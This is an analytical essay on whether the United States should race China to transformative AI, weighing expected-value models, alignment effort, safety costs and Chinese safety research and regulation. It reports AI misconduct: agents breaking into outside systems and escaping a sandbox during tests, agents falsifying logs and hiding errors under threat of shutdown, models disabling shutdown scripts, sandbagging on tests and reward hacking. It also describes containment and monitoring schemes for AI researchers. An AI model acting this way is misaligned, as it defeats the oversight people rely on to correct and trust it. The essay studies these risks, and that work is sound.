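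Racing here is a gamble between the best and the worst of the three outcomes, while holding back guarantees the middle one. Ranking the outcomes isn't enough to choose between racing and holding back. When a reader suggested that niplav could have stated his order of preference without the numbers, niplav replied that an action's value also depends on how likely it is to lead to each outcome.

Racing scores 0.1325 higher than holding back if the United States wins and 0.0825 lower if the PRC wins. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, these become a gain of about 0.071 and a loss of about 0.039, which leaves the advantage of 0.03. The gain comes from the assumption that the United States in a race would be both safer than an unhurried PRC and better to live under. About half of the loss arises because a race makes the PRC more dangerous, and the rest because it makes a PRC-led future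 slightly worse if humanity survives.

niplav ranks a future in which the United States arrives first without a race second only to the MAGIC future, but he gives it no figure, so slowing down within the lead never enters the calculation.

### How far each input could move

Racing is ahead by so little that moderate changes to the inputs would reverse the result. The table gives the break-even value for each input if the others stay at their baseline. niplav didn't calculate these values, but they follow from his mean estimates.

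| Input | Baseline | Racing is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the United States wins a race | 53% | Above 38% |
| p(doom) if the United States wins a race | 10% | Below 16% |
| p(doom) if the PRC wins a race | 20% | Below 29% |
| p(doom) if the PRC builds TAI without a race | 15% | Above 11% |
| Value of a US-led future after a race | 0.95 | Above 0.88 |
| Value of a PRC-led future after a race | 0.80 | Above 0.71 |
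| Value of a PRC-led future without a race | 0.85 | Below 0.89 |

The first figure, 0.38, is the 0.0825 that racing loses if the PRC wins, divided by the 0.215 difference in value between an American win and a Chinese one. In the model, the United States' chance of winning is well above this, and the length of the lead hardly matters. If the two states were level, each would win half the time and racing would still be worth about 0.75. With the chosen dates, the PRC would have to be more than three years ahead for holding back to be the better choice.

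The result is much more sensitive to what the PRC would do without a race. If the absence of a race cut the PRC's p(doom) by nine points instead of five, holding back would be worth more than racing. Smaller changes are enough if they occur together. With a p(doom) of 13% and a value of 0.87, for example, holding back would be worth about 0.757, slightly more than racing. So a reader who accepts the rest of the model but thinks an unhurried PRC would be somewhat more careful than niplav assumes should conclude that holding back is better.

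### What the simulation adds

The means can be worked out by hand, so the simulation adds only the spread around them. niplav ran 100,000 trials for each policy, which leaves a random error of only about 0.001 in the averages, so the gap of 0.03 isn't due to sampling error. Running more trials wouldn't make the conclusion more secure, because the doubt is about the inputs.

The results vary less with a race (variance 0.123) than without one (0.161), because niplav is less sure about how good a PRC-led future would be than about a US-led one, and in a race the PRC leads only about half the time. On these figures, someone who dislikes uncertainty would have a further reason to prefer racing.

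The value ranges also include futures worse than extinction, which score below zero. niplav's inputs imply that these occur in about 2.6% of runs with a race and 2.9% without one, so the risk of them is nearly the same under both policies. The runs without a race are more likely to score above the MAGIC benchmark of 1. niplav concludes that neither policy stochastically dominates the other. A dominant policy would be at least as likely as the other to exceed any given score.

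The variances describe how unsure niplav is about his inputs, and they understate how widely the actual futures could differ. A run with a p(doom) of 15% multiplies the value of the future by 0.85 instead of ending in extinction 15% of the time, which leaves out a large source of variation but doesn't change the averages.

### Advocating MAGIC

The second result concerns a more active kind of restraint, in which the United States stays out of the race and tries to persuade its allies and the PRC to join MAGIC. It might do this by demonstrating "model organisms" of alignment failures, which are AI systems that researchers deliberately misalign so that others can see and study the problem. In the model, if the attempt fails, the PRC builds TAI alone without a race.

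```
EV(advocating MAGIC) = s x 0.98 x 1 + (1 - s) x 0.7225
where s is the chance that the PRC and the others join
```

niplav tried two values for this chance, and the hand calculation agrees with both of his printed averages:

| Policy | By hand, on the means | His printed average |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.755 | 0.754 |
| Advocating MAGIC, 10% chance of success | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Advocating MAGIC, 20% chance of success | 0.774 | 0.774 |

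He said that advocacy is better than racing if its chance of success is at least 20%, but 20% is only the higher of the two values he tried. With his mean estimates, the break-even chance is about 12%. Success would be worth about 0.225 more than racing and failure about 0.032 less, so the possible gain is about seven times the possible loss.

The low threshold depends on how good MAGIC would be. If MAGIC had a p(doom) of 10%, the same as the United States in a race, advocacy would need about an 18% chance of success. The threshold also depends on what happens after a refusal. If the United States could return to the race without losing anything, any chance of success would justify the attempt. If it lost part of its lead by trying, the threshold would be between zero and 12%, as long as racing late was still better than standing aside.

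Advocacy also has a less certain outcome than racing. At a 20% chance of success, its variance is 0.141, compared with 0.124 for racing, because the PRC still builds TAI alone in the other 80% of cases, and the model's estimate of how good that future would be is very uncertain.

niplav wrote the piece as a dialogue, and his sceptical character says that a 10% chance of MAGIC "doesn't sound crazy" but that 20% is too high to believe. With only those two results to go on, the sceptic would race. With the break-even at 12%, he would have to decide whether the PRC's chance of joining was nearer to one in ten or one in seven.

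## What alignment effort buys and what it costs in speed

A race can raise p(doom) by cutting alignment effort, meaning the researchers and computing power that developers devote to alignment and the delays they accept for it. The harm depends on how much that effort lowers the risk. Halving the effort does little damage if even ten times as much would barely change the odds, but if a modest effort would prevent most catastrophes, losing it could be disastrous.

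### Three views of the problem

Some people think alignment is easy enough that extra effort adds little. Companies already have to make their models do what customers ask, because few people would pay for a model that ignored them. The blogger Rohit Krishnan argues in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that much of what people call AI safety is ordinary engineering that companies might call "product". A race would not stop them doing that work. But success with today's models may not carry over to stronger ones. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that alignment could get worse as systems improve, because they will act more independently, scheme more consistently, have options that never came up in training, and be clever enough to draw strange lessons from their training.

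Others think alignment is so hard that ordinary effort adds little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks people working on alignment with AI's help would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right conclusion would be to stop trying to reach superintelligence with anything like current methods. If he is right, a larger safety team or a few more months would hardly help, but a complete halt would.

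An intermediate view is that alignment won't happen by default but a serious effort could achieve it. *Different senses of alignment by default* calls this "tractable alignment" and says it would take targeted research, plausible changes in policy and more concern for safety among laboratory staff. The researcher Buck Shlegeris has moved towards this view. He once thought the problem needed deep new insights, but he now thinks that about 40 known measures, none especially hard, would probably remove most of it. He has also become much more pessimistic about how many of these measures companies have the time or willingness to carry out. If he is right about both, a race would do great harm by taking away effort that would have worked.

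The table uses invented numbers to compare the three views. A race reduces alignment effort from high to low, and a future without catastrophe is worth 100.

| View of alignment | p(doom) with high effort | p(doom) with low effort | Expected value lost | Share of the chance of survival lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 2% | 1 | 1% |
| In between | 15% | 40% | 25 | 29% |
| Hard | 94% | 95% | 1 | 17% |

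A race lowers the chance of survival by as few percentage points on the hard view as on the easy one. But when survival is unlikely, having the better leader is also worth less, because people benefit from it only if humanity survives. Suppose the United States is certain to win a race but makes little alignment effort, while without a race the PRC is certain to arrive first and makes a high effort. Holding back is better if a PRC-led future is worth more than 99% of a US-led one on the easy view, 71% on the middle view and 83% on the hard view. So a pessimist can't ignore even one percentage point of p(doom), unless effort makes no difference.

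niplav's model leans towards the idea that effort adds little, since he considers success at alignment "not very elastic to human effort". A reader objected that this assumes the conclusion, because the reason AI races are bad is that they favour contestants who put in less effort. niplav replied that his lower figures for MAGIC and for the PRC without a race did give effort a role. He conceded that it might have been a mistake to stress inelasticity when his numbers were "actually quite elastic". The true effect could be larger, he said, but he was sceptical.

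His reply shows that effort has some effect in the model, but it doesn't justify the size of that effect. With the other inputs unchanged, holding back would match racing only if the absence of a race cut the PRC's p(doom) by about 44%, rather than the 25% he assumed.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has tried to quantify how risk depends on alignment effort. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five situations that differ in how much political will there is and how much time that leaves for safety work.

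| Plan | Who is trying | What they have to work with |
|---|---|---|
| A | The leading states, under a strong international agreement | About ten years of slow, controlled development and heavy investment in safety |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead for the purpose | One to three years of concentrated safety work |
| C | The leading company, which is willing to use its lead | Two to nine months, followed by a quick and possibly makeshift handover of the work to AI systems |
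| D | A small team inside a company, with little support from above | A limited amount of computing power, used to get safety research out of AI systems and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
| E | Almost nobody | Hardly anything, so the priority is to build political will |

Greenblatt estimated the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, gives his estimate for Plan D as about 45%. The essay describes Plan D as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. Greenblatt has since become less optimistic about Plan A, and his recent estimates are about 19% for Plan A and 45% for Plan D. On these figures, moving from D to A would cut the risk by 58%, compared with 84% on his earlier ones.

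These estimates imply that the first efforts are the most valuable. Going from almost no effort to a small, poorly supported team lowers the risk by 30 percentage points. Going from there to an international agreement and a decade of work lowers it by another 26 points on the newer figures. Greenblatt made a similar claim in the online discussion *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?*. He thought a developer that spent 5% more resources than its short-term commercial interest required would have a reasonable chance of avoiding takeover, with a remaining risk of perhaps 50%. If so, a race that led a company to disband its last safety team could do as much harm as one that prevented an international agreement.

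Greenblatt came second out of 413 entrants in a 2025 contest to forecast AI progress, which is a good reason to take seriously his forecasts of how fast AI will improve. Nobody, however, has a track record of predicting AI takeovers. His figures also don't isolate the effect of alignment effort. A world that reached Plan A would probably have more capable governments than one in Plan D, which would lower the risk even without more alignment effort. People in the Plan A world might also have seen frightening evidence that alignment was hard, in which case the benefit of effort would be larger than the difference between the two figures.

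It is also unclear which plan a PRC without a competitor would resemble. To reach the 44% reduction that niplav's model requires, the PRC would need about three quarters of the proportional benefit that Greenblatt now expects from Plan A, without the agreement or the foreign inspectors. The figures cover only takeover by misaligned AI, so a full estimate must also include the risks from war and from people misusing AI they control.

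### Whether AI could supply the effort

Alignment work could take fewer years than it does now if AI can do the research. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Greenblatt helped to write, describes a version of Plan A in which the United States and the PRC delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts and set billions of them to work on alignment. According to Alexander, this would provide tens of billions of researcher-years, far more than hiring people could.

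These AI researchers might themselves be misaligned, and could deliberately do poor work and present it as good in order to keep their own goals. The plan therefore relies at first on containing the systems rather than trusting them. They would run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers would also test the defences and study models they had deliberately misaligned. People would rely on the systems' alignment research only after the systems had helped to make themselves more trustworthy.

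This supports part of the case for racing, because stronger AI would speed up alignment research. But the checks take time, and a developer in a close race would be tempted to skip them. One important check is to read a system's written reasoning before it acts. Alexander expects developers to keep that reasoning readable when safety matters more to them than speed, which suggests they might give it up in a race if unreadable reasoning performed better. Soares's objection also applies here. If people can't tell good alignment research from bad, a billion AI researchers would only produce wrong answers faster.

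A long delay is risky even if neither state gains on the other. Alexander points out that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters could happen while the world waits for AI that might have prevented them. If these have a combined probability of 0.2% a year, waiting ten years would add about two percentage points of risk, much less than the 26-point benefit of moving from Plan D to Plan A in Greenblatt's newer figures. Waiting a century would add about 18 points, so this is a stronger argument against very long delays than against a ten-year one.

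### What safety rules cost

Alexander also estimated, in Astral Codex Ten in November 2025, how much safety regulation would slow American laboratories. He looked at the main American proposals of the time, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These would require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties. METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that already run such tests, spend an estimated $5 million and $15 million a year. Alexander allowed $25 million for a company to run the tests itself, which is about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train a model such as GPT-6. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1%. He added another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits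 and devices that report where chips are.

If the rules raised costs by 2%, a tenfold American advantage in computing power would fall to about 9.8-fold. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time, the rules would shorten that lead by three to six days.

Alexander would have to be badly wrong about the cost of the rules for them to matter. If they added 10% to costs, the same conversion gives a loss of two to four weeks. Alexander also considers ten burdens of that size, which would together double the cost of training and use up roughly four to seven months, most or all of the current American lead. Selling advanced chips to China would do more damage. Alexander cites a projection that it could cut the American advantage to about twofold, equivalent to losing eight to 17 months if the advantage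 starts at tenfold.

He adds that safety rules might help the United States stay ahead. Stronger security that stops dangerous models from escaping also keeps out Chinese spies, and tracking chips makes them harder to smuggle. American caution could also strengthen officials in Beijing who want China to be more cautious. Modest rules now might prevent an accident that would lead to much harsher rules.

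Krishnan accepts most of these points but thinks Alexander should have measured how much safety work slows the whole organisation. Other teams have to wait for safety staff's approval, change plans and hold more meetings, so they try out new ideas more slowly. He compares this to Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees but, in his view, slows it by far more than 2.5%. He also worries that more compliance work could put off talented young researchers. On security, he thinks companies already guard their models closely, and he doubts that Chinese progress depends on theft.

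Krishnan doesn't measure how much Facebook's lawyers slow it down, and he concedes that they may prevent enough trouble to be worth it. His objection is still reasonable. If TAI is two years away and Chinese laboratories, now four to eight months behind, keep their present pace, safety work would have to slow American laboratories by 14% to 25% for the Chinese to catch up by then. If TAI is ten years away, a constant slowdown of 3% to 6% would be enough. Krishnan's concern is therefore more serious for people who expect TAI later, unless Chinese laboratories depend on American progress and slow down too.

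He also shows how much the answer depends on other beliefs. He thinks even a moderate delay could be disastrous if AI can improve itself rapidly, the first state to reach superintelligence wins everything, and the race is close. But he thinks being six months slower might be fine if the United States has a durable advantage. He recommends judging each rule separately. This is sensible because a requirement to publish a safety policy and a requirement to wait for an auditor could have very different effects on speed.

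Neither writer's argument settles how much lead a large alignment effort would use up. The rules Alexander examined mostly require companies to test models and disclose the results. They don't require a company to stop for nine months, as it might under Plan C, or to spend years on safety, as under Plan B. The closest comparison is Greenblatt's extra 5% of resources. By Alexander's conversion, this would shorten the lead by one to two weeks, which seems a very small loss if it brings the risk of takeover down to 50%. Reducing the risk far below 50% would probably take months or years.

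### How a developer spends a lead

Like Aschenbrenner, one participant in the discussion of *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?* wanted a larger American advantage so that the United States could use part of its lead to work on safety without anyone else's cooperation. They cared somewhat less about whether the PRC would misuse controllable superintelligence.

A simple model with invented numbers shows why this works only with a long lead. Both states begin with a p(doom) of 45%. Each month the United States spends on safety lowers its p(doom) by three percentage points but leaves the PRC's unchanged. Survival is worth 95 if the United States leads and 80 if the PRC does. The United States knows only that its lead falls within the stated range, with every length equally likely.

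| Months spent on safety | Expected value with a lead of 4–8 months | Expected value with a lead of 0–2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.3 | 52.3 |
| 1 | 55.1 | 49.6 |
| 2 | 58.0 | 44.0 |
| 4 | 63.7 | 44.0 |
| 5 | 60.9 | 44.0 |
| 6 | 56.7 | 44.0 |

With the longer lead, the best choice in the table is for the United States to spend four months on alignment, which is all the lead it can be sure it has. In the close race, its best choice is to spend no time on alignment, although the research is just as productive. Spending even one month makes the outcome worse because it gives the PRC a 50% chance of arriving first.

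Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that two states that are neck and neck should race less. In this example, that is good advice only if both states follow it. If both stopped for the same month, the United States would keep its narrow lead and the expected value would rise from 52.3 to 55.1. An agreement is therefore most useful when slowing down alone would be too risky for either side.

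The result also depends on how dangerous the PRC would be if it arrived first. If its p(doom) were 25% instead of 45%, losing would be much less harmful, and spending a month on safety in the close race would raise the expected value to 57.6. An American leader who wrongly believed that the PRC was reckless would rush when slowing down was safer.

### How American companies have behaved

A lead makes AI safer only if the developer is willing to give up some of it for safety work. The essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives evidence that companies fail to take even less demanding measures. SaferAI, which rates companies on safety, gives Anthropic the highest overall score, 35%. A company that adopted every best practice already used by at least one of the rated companies would score 59%. The head of CeSIA blames competitive pressure and wants governments to enforce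 these practices, but acknowledges having an interest, since CeSIA does this kind of advocacy.

Competition may not explain the whole gap. Anthropic has repeatedly and accidentally rewarded models during training for how their written reasoning looked. This can teach a model to write acceptable reasoning that no longer reveals what it is doing. That mistake has no obvious commercial benefit, so poor internal procedures are a more likely cause, though haste could have contributed to them.

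Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is clearer evidence. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped this pledge to avoid slowing down, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A developer in a close race would behave this way in the model above. Anthropic also competes with other American companies, so a long US lead over the PRC would not be enough to make it pause.

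Events that summer suggest the opposite. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, said in August that it had halted external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

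These pauses show that competition doesn't always prevent a company from slowing down. The August pauses were short compared with a lead of four to eight months, and they affected only some of the companies' work. OpenAI's September pause is a harder test because it has no fixed end date. But each company paused after its systems had already done something alarming. If a dangerous system showed no such warning signs, its developer would have to pause as a precaution, and Anthropic is no longer willing to promise that unless it has a lead.

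## What Chinese laboratories and authorities do about alignment today

In his model, niplav assigned the PRC twice the American p(doom) in a race, partly because he thought alignment gets less attention in China. The evidence on Chinese companies mostly supports that view, although some American companies do little better. Chinese research institutes and officials take loss of control more seriously than the companies do, but little of what they have written so far requires developers to do anything specific about it.

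### Four things "safety" can mean

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so an official who calls for safer AI could mean several things. The official may want political control, so that a chatbot doesn't give a forbidden account of Chinese history, or protection against misuse, so that it doesn't tell a user how to make a nerve agent. The official may also want reliability, so that it doesn't invent a court case, or control of the AI itself, so that it doesn't disable the shutdown script when it learns that an engineer is about to switch it off.

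Only work on loss of control directly reduces the chance that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe. Preventing misuse can also lower p(doom), for instance by stopping someone from designing a pandemic virus, but an AI that refuses every dangerous request could still pursue its own goals.

Engineers train a model to avoid forbidden political topics with much the same methods they use to make it refuse to help with weapons, so censorship gives Chinese companies practice in shaping what a model does. But skill at censorship is weak evidence of skill at alignment. A censor can judge an answer by reading it, while reading answers may not expose a deceptive model, which might give good ones whenever it detects signs of a test.

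People close to China's regulators told Graylin at the Shanghai conference that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, and that the regulators pay little attention to the misuse of AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. He concluded that the regulators would probably not act on proposals about AI escaping human control, but might be more open to proposals for stopping criminals and terrorists.

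### What the companies do

According to Graylin and colleagues, frontier Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as complying with the rules rather than as a research priority. Their developers do what the government requires, which they already find burdensome, and give little priority to the risk of losing control of AI.

This evidence comes from conversations with unnamed people at one event. Some of them wanted the US to relax its chip controls and argued that laboratories short of computing power cut corners on safety, so they had a reason to understate their companies' safety work. But companies usually prefer to look responsible, which makes the admission more believable.

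The companies' recent actions fit Graylin's description fairly well. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has created an "AI data and safety" department at the same level as its model development team. The department grew out of a data team, and it reportedly finds, generates, cleans and grades training data. Its head used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok, a background better suited to controlling content than to researching deceptive AI.

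*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the risk that people would use the model for hacking. Open weights attract users, so waiting probably put Z.ai at some disadvantage, but nobody can recall weights after release. The delay shows that a Chinese company will sometimes put caution ahead of speed, although Z.ai was worried about misuse rather than misalignment.

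DeepSeek's work on reward hacking is closer to alignment. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Concordia AI, a research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore, has reported on how DeepSeek reduces it. This matters for alignment because a model that learns to cheat in training may also learn to cheat its users. But Krishnan would still call this kind of safety work "product", because customers want a coding assistant that fixes the bug instead of deleting the failing test.

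In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed commitments on the safety of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*). An industry alliance organised the commitments and had earlier worked on agent standards, but neither effort shows how much any company spends on keeping its agents under control.

Chinese models already do some of the things that such work is supposed to prevent. While UK AISI was testing Moonshot's Kimi K3 in August 2026, the model got around its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it from reaching anything outside, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The incident shows that Chinese developers can't leave the problem to whoever has the most advanced system. It doesn't show that Chinese models are more dangerous than American ones,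 which had done the same or worse that summer.

### Who does the research

Much of China's published safety research comes from universities. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted about six frontier AI safety papers a month with substantial contributions from Chinese authors from April 2023, and nearly 15 a month in the six months before the report came out in May 2024. The group's database held more than 700 papers by November 2025, according to its *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). If the counting method stayed the same, the later papers appeared at about 30 a month, five times the 2023 rate.

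Many of these papers cover topics that have little to do with loss of control, such as watermarking AI-generated text, detecting deepfakes and resisting attacks by hackers. The count also leaves out papers on smaller models, though some of those papers may be useful for alignment. The total is therefore better evidence of growing interest than of the amount of alignment research.

Alignment was the most common subject in 2024, but Concordia AI defined it broadly, as controlling what AI systems tend to do and making their actions good for society. This included research on making models forget unwanted knowledge, getting several agents to follow social norms, and comparing how models handle human values in different languages. Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University was doing early work on the harder problem of how a weaker system can correct a stronger one, which people would face if they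 had to supervise AI more capable than themselves. Research on interpretability, or what happens inside a model, was rare, partly because Concordia AI excluded much of the Chinese work on it for using models that were too small.

The 2024 report named 11 key research groups. A group qualified if one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors, where senior scientists usually appear, on at least three of the papers. Most of the groups were at universities, including Peking, Tsinghua, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. Others were at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, Microsoft's research centre in Asia and ByteDance. Chinese industry was even less active than this list suggests, because Microsoft is American and the ByteDance researchers who did the relevant work lived in the United States. But eight of the 11 groups had a senior safety researcher with a major research honour,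 so the field was attracting able people.

The newer papers are more often about agents that misbehave. A team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile tested ten advanced models on tasks they could complete only by doing something harmful. Eight of them did so, or misbehaved in a related way, more than 65% of the time. Some agents falsified logs and hid errors when it appeared that they might be shut down. Better reasoning did not reduce the misbehaviour but made it more open, as the models broke the rules and gave reasons for it instead of deceiving people. A Fudan University team, which used an automated system to build its tests, found instead that stronger agents disguised what they were doing as legitimate, while weaker ones did harm through incompetence. Both papers appear in Concordia AI's selection, and their disagreement suggests that the form of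 misbehaviour depends heavily on the test.

Shanghai AI Laboratory developed AgentDoG, a monitor that flags an agent's unsafe actions and identifies where the danger came from and how the agent failed. The lab's researchers say it is better at this diagnosis than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, though they also designed one of the benchmarks that came with it. They released the monitor openly, so any Chinese company could use it.

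These projects mostly detect misalignment rather than prevent it. Detection helps because a developer can't fix a problem it doesn't know about, but a university team can only publish what it finds. Moonshot and DeepSeek decide for themselves whether to change how they train their models in response.

### How the models perform in safety tests

Concordia AI also runs a monitoring platform that tests Chinese and foreign models. It scores their abilities in dangerous fields and the strength of their safeguards, and combines these scores into a risk index. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, published in May, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

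*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, an earlier edition, reports that the highest risk index any model had reached so far rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for hacking and 17% for chemical risks. Because this measure keeps the worst result to date, it can never fall, and it doesn't show how the typical model changed.

The same edition compared model families over a year. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk in every field. In three Chinese families, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, hacking, biological and chemical risks peaked early and then fell. So Chinese companies can improve their safeguards when they try to or are made to. The edition reported no similar improvement in these families' loss-of-control risk, but the family in which that risk rose sharply was American, xAI's Grok.

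In August 2026, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, and changes to the tests may account for part of the rise.

Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory have tested models for many of the risks that worry alignment researchers elsewhere. The seven kinds they study are hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, deception and scheming, AI research that escapes human control, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The last four concern loss of control. For each risk, they propose a "yellow line" and a "red line" as warnings. The February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), also proposes ways to reduce the risks.

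The laboratory's guiding principle is the "AI-45° Law", which says that developers should make their systems safer as fast as they make them more capable. The name refers to the diagonal on a graph of capability against safety. If Chinese companies followed the law, niplav's figure for the PRC would be much too high. They have not promised to, and it would be hard to enforce anyway, because nobody has a common scale for measuring capability and safety.

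Triolo considers the laboratory perhaps the most technically capable Chinese institution for testing advanced AI. It trains large models itself, so its engineers know how training works and how tests can give misleading results. It treats safety as an engineering problem throughout a model's development, not just as content moderation. But it competes with the companies whose models it might evaluate. Triolo found little public evidence that it can demand access to unreleased models from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Baidu, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a model (Graylin and colleagues). Without that access, it may discover a dangerous tendency only after a company has released the model.

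### How Chinese companies compare with American ones

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark chairs, grades AI companies on safety twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. The category closest to alignment is existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could escape human control. The table shows the grades for that category from the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which covered eight of the nine companies.

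| Company | Overall result, summer 2026 | Existential safety, winter 2025 | Answered the summer survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ | D | Yes |
| OpenAI (US) | C | D | Yes |
| Google DeepMind (US-owned) | C | D | Yes |
| Meta (US) | Passed, in fourth place | F | Yes |
| Alibaba (China) | Passed, in fifth or sixth place | F | No |
| Z.ai (China) | Passed, in fifth or sixth place | F | Yes |
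| xAI (US) | Failed, in seventh place | F | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | Failed | F | No |

The ninth company, Mistral of France, also failed and did not answer the survey.

In existential safety, three leading companies did better than all the others, American and Chinese alike. Meta and xAI did as badly as the three Chinese companies. The leaders were only one grade better, and existential safety was again the weakest category in summer 2026, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause if their systems became too dangerous.

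So p(doom) if the United States wins depends on which American company builds transformative AI first. The index supports niplav's assumption that an American winner would take more care than a Chinese one if the winner is Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but it gives no reason to expect more care from xAI than from Alibaba or Z.ai.

Some of the gap may come from what companies disclose rather than what they do. The reviewers relied mainly on public documents and reporting, supplemented by the survey. Three of the four companies that did not return the survey failed, and every company that returned it passed. A company with a good safety team that published nothing could get the same grade as a company with no safety team. Openness also counts directly toward the grade. In the winter edition, ten indicators measured information sharing and four measured existential safety.

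Disclosure can't be the whole explanation, since Z.ai answered the survey and still came below four of the five American companies, while Alibaba passed without answering. Silence is also some evidence about conduct, because a company with impressive safety work would usually want its customers and regulators to know. Chinese companies may soon reveal more because investors require it. Z.ai and MiniMax had to publish prospectuses before they sold shares, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* describes these as a new source on how such companies talk about safety.

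Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release open-weight models, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai could make the same complaint. The objection has some force for misuse, because a business that runs an open model can add safeguards suited to its own work. It has much less force for loss of control, because if training has given a model bad goals, most businesses that download it will be less able to notice than the company that trained it.

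The institute has long campaigned for drastic action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. That could make the grades harsh, but not obviously harsher for Chinese companies than for others.

Greenblatt's plans give a rough idea of how much the difference could affect p(doom). The leading American companies are close to Plan D, with its 45% risk of takeover, while a Chinese company that does only what the rules require would be closer to Plan E, with 75%. By these figures, takeover would be about 1.7 times as likely if a Chinese company won than if an American one did, a little less than the factor of two that niplav assumed. The true ratio could be lower, because Chinese companies can copy safety methods that American laboratories publish, or higher, if applying those methods takes experienced people.

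### What the Chinese state requires

Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control, and he explicitly mentioned loss of control, apparently for the first time in connection with AI. One leading AI safety researcher joked to Triolo that he could have written Xi's remarks himself. But according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among China specialists hosted by Stanford University, it is not clear from the speech or other policy signals that China's leaders are worried about alignment as researchers abroad understand it. "Control" can also mean political control or protection from hackers.

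Documents written below Xi's level are more specific. The table lists the main bodies and measures.

| Body or measure | Legal force | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Guidance | Treated at length |
| AI Safety Working Group of the standards committee TC260 (March 2026) | Drafts standards, which may be voluntary or mandatory | Agents are a priority, but deception is not listed by name |
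| AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 (February 2026) | Companies sign up for testing | Included in the design, but only partly in the tests announced |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (February 2025) | A network of institutions, not a regulator | A subject for discussion and research |
| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Broad duties for developers | Named as a risk |
| Ethics review measures (April 2026) | Binding | Depends on how committees apply them |
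| Regulation on AI companions (in force since July 2026) | Binding | Not covered |

The AI Safety Governance Framework has moved furthest towards the concerns of alignment researchers. TC260, the committee that writes most of China's AI safety standards, drafted it under the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In the first version, in 2024, the committee wrote that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. In 2025, it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control (The Straits Times).

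TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes beyond such scenarios to observed behaviour. It lists deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing instructions among the flaws of AI models, alongside invented facts and weak defences against hackers. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did badly when they recognised a test, and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. It also warns that insufficient alignment in training can leave a model without a real grasp of its safety rules. The preface says AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and asks whether people will be able to foresee and control where this leads.

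An American safety researcher could have written much of this. But the framework also describes innovation and development as the first priority, and it covers political content, biased data and the supply of foreign chips as well as loss of control. An official who treated it as a list of tasks could complete most of them without funding any alignment research.

The framework also lacks legal force. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, described version 2.0 as non-binding but thought it might indicate which technical standards, and possibly regulations, would follow. Version 3.0's stated aim is again to build consensus on good practice. If Carnegie is right, whether the standards that follow cover loss of control would help show how seriously officials take it.

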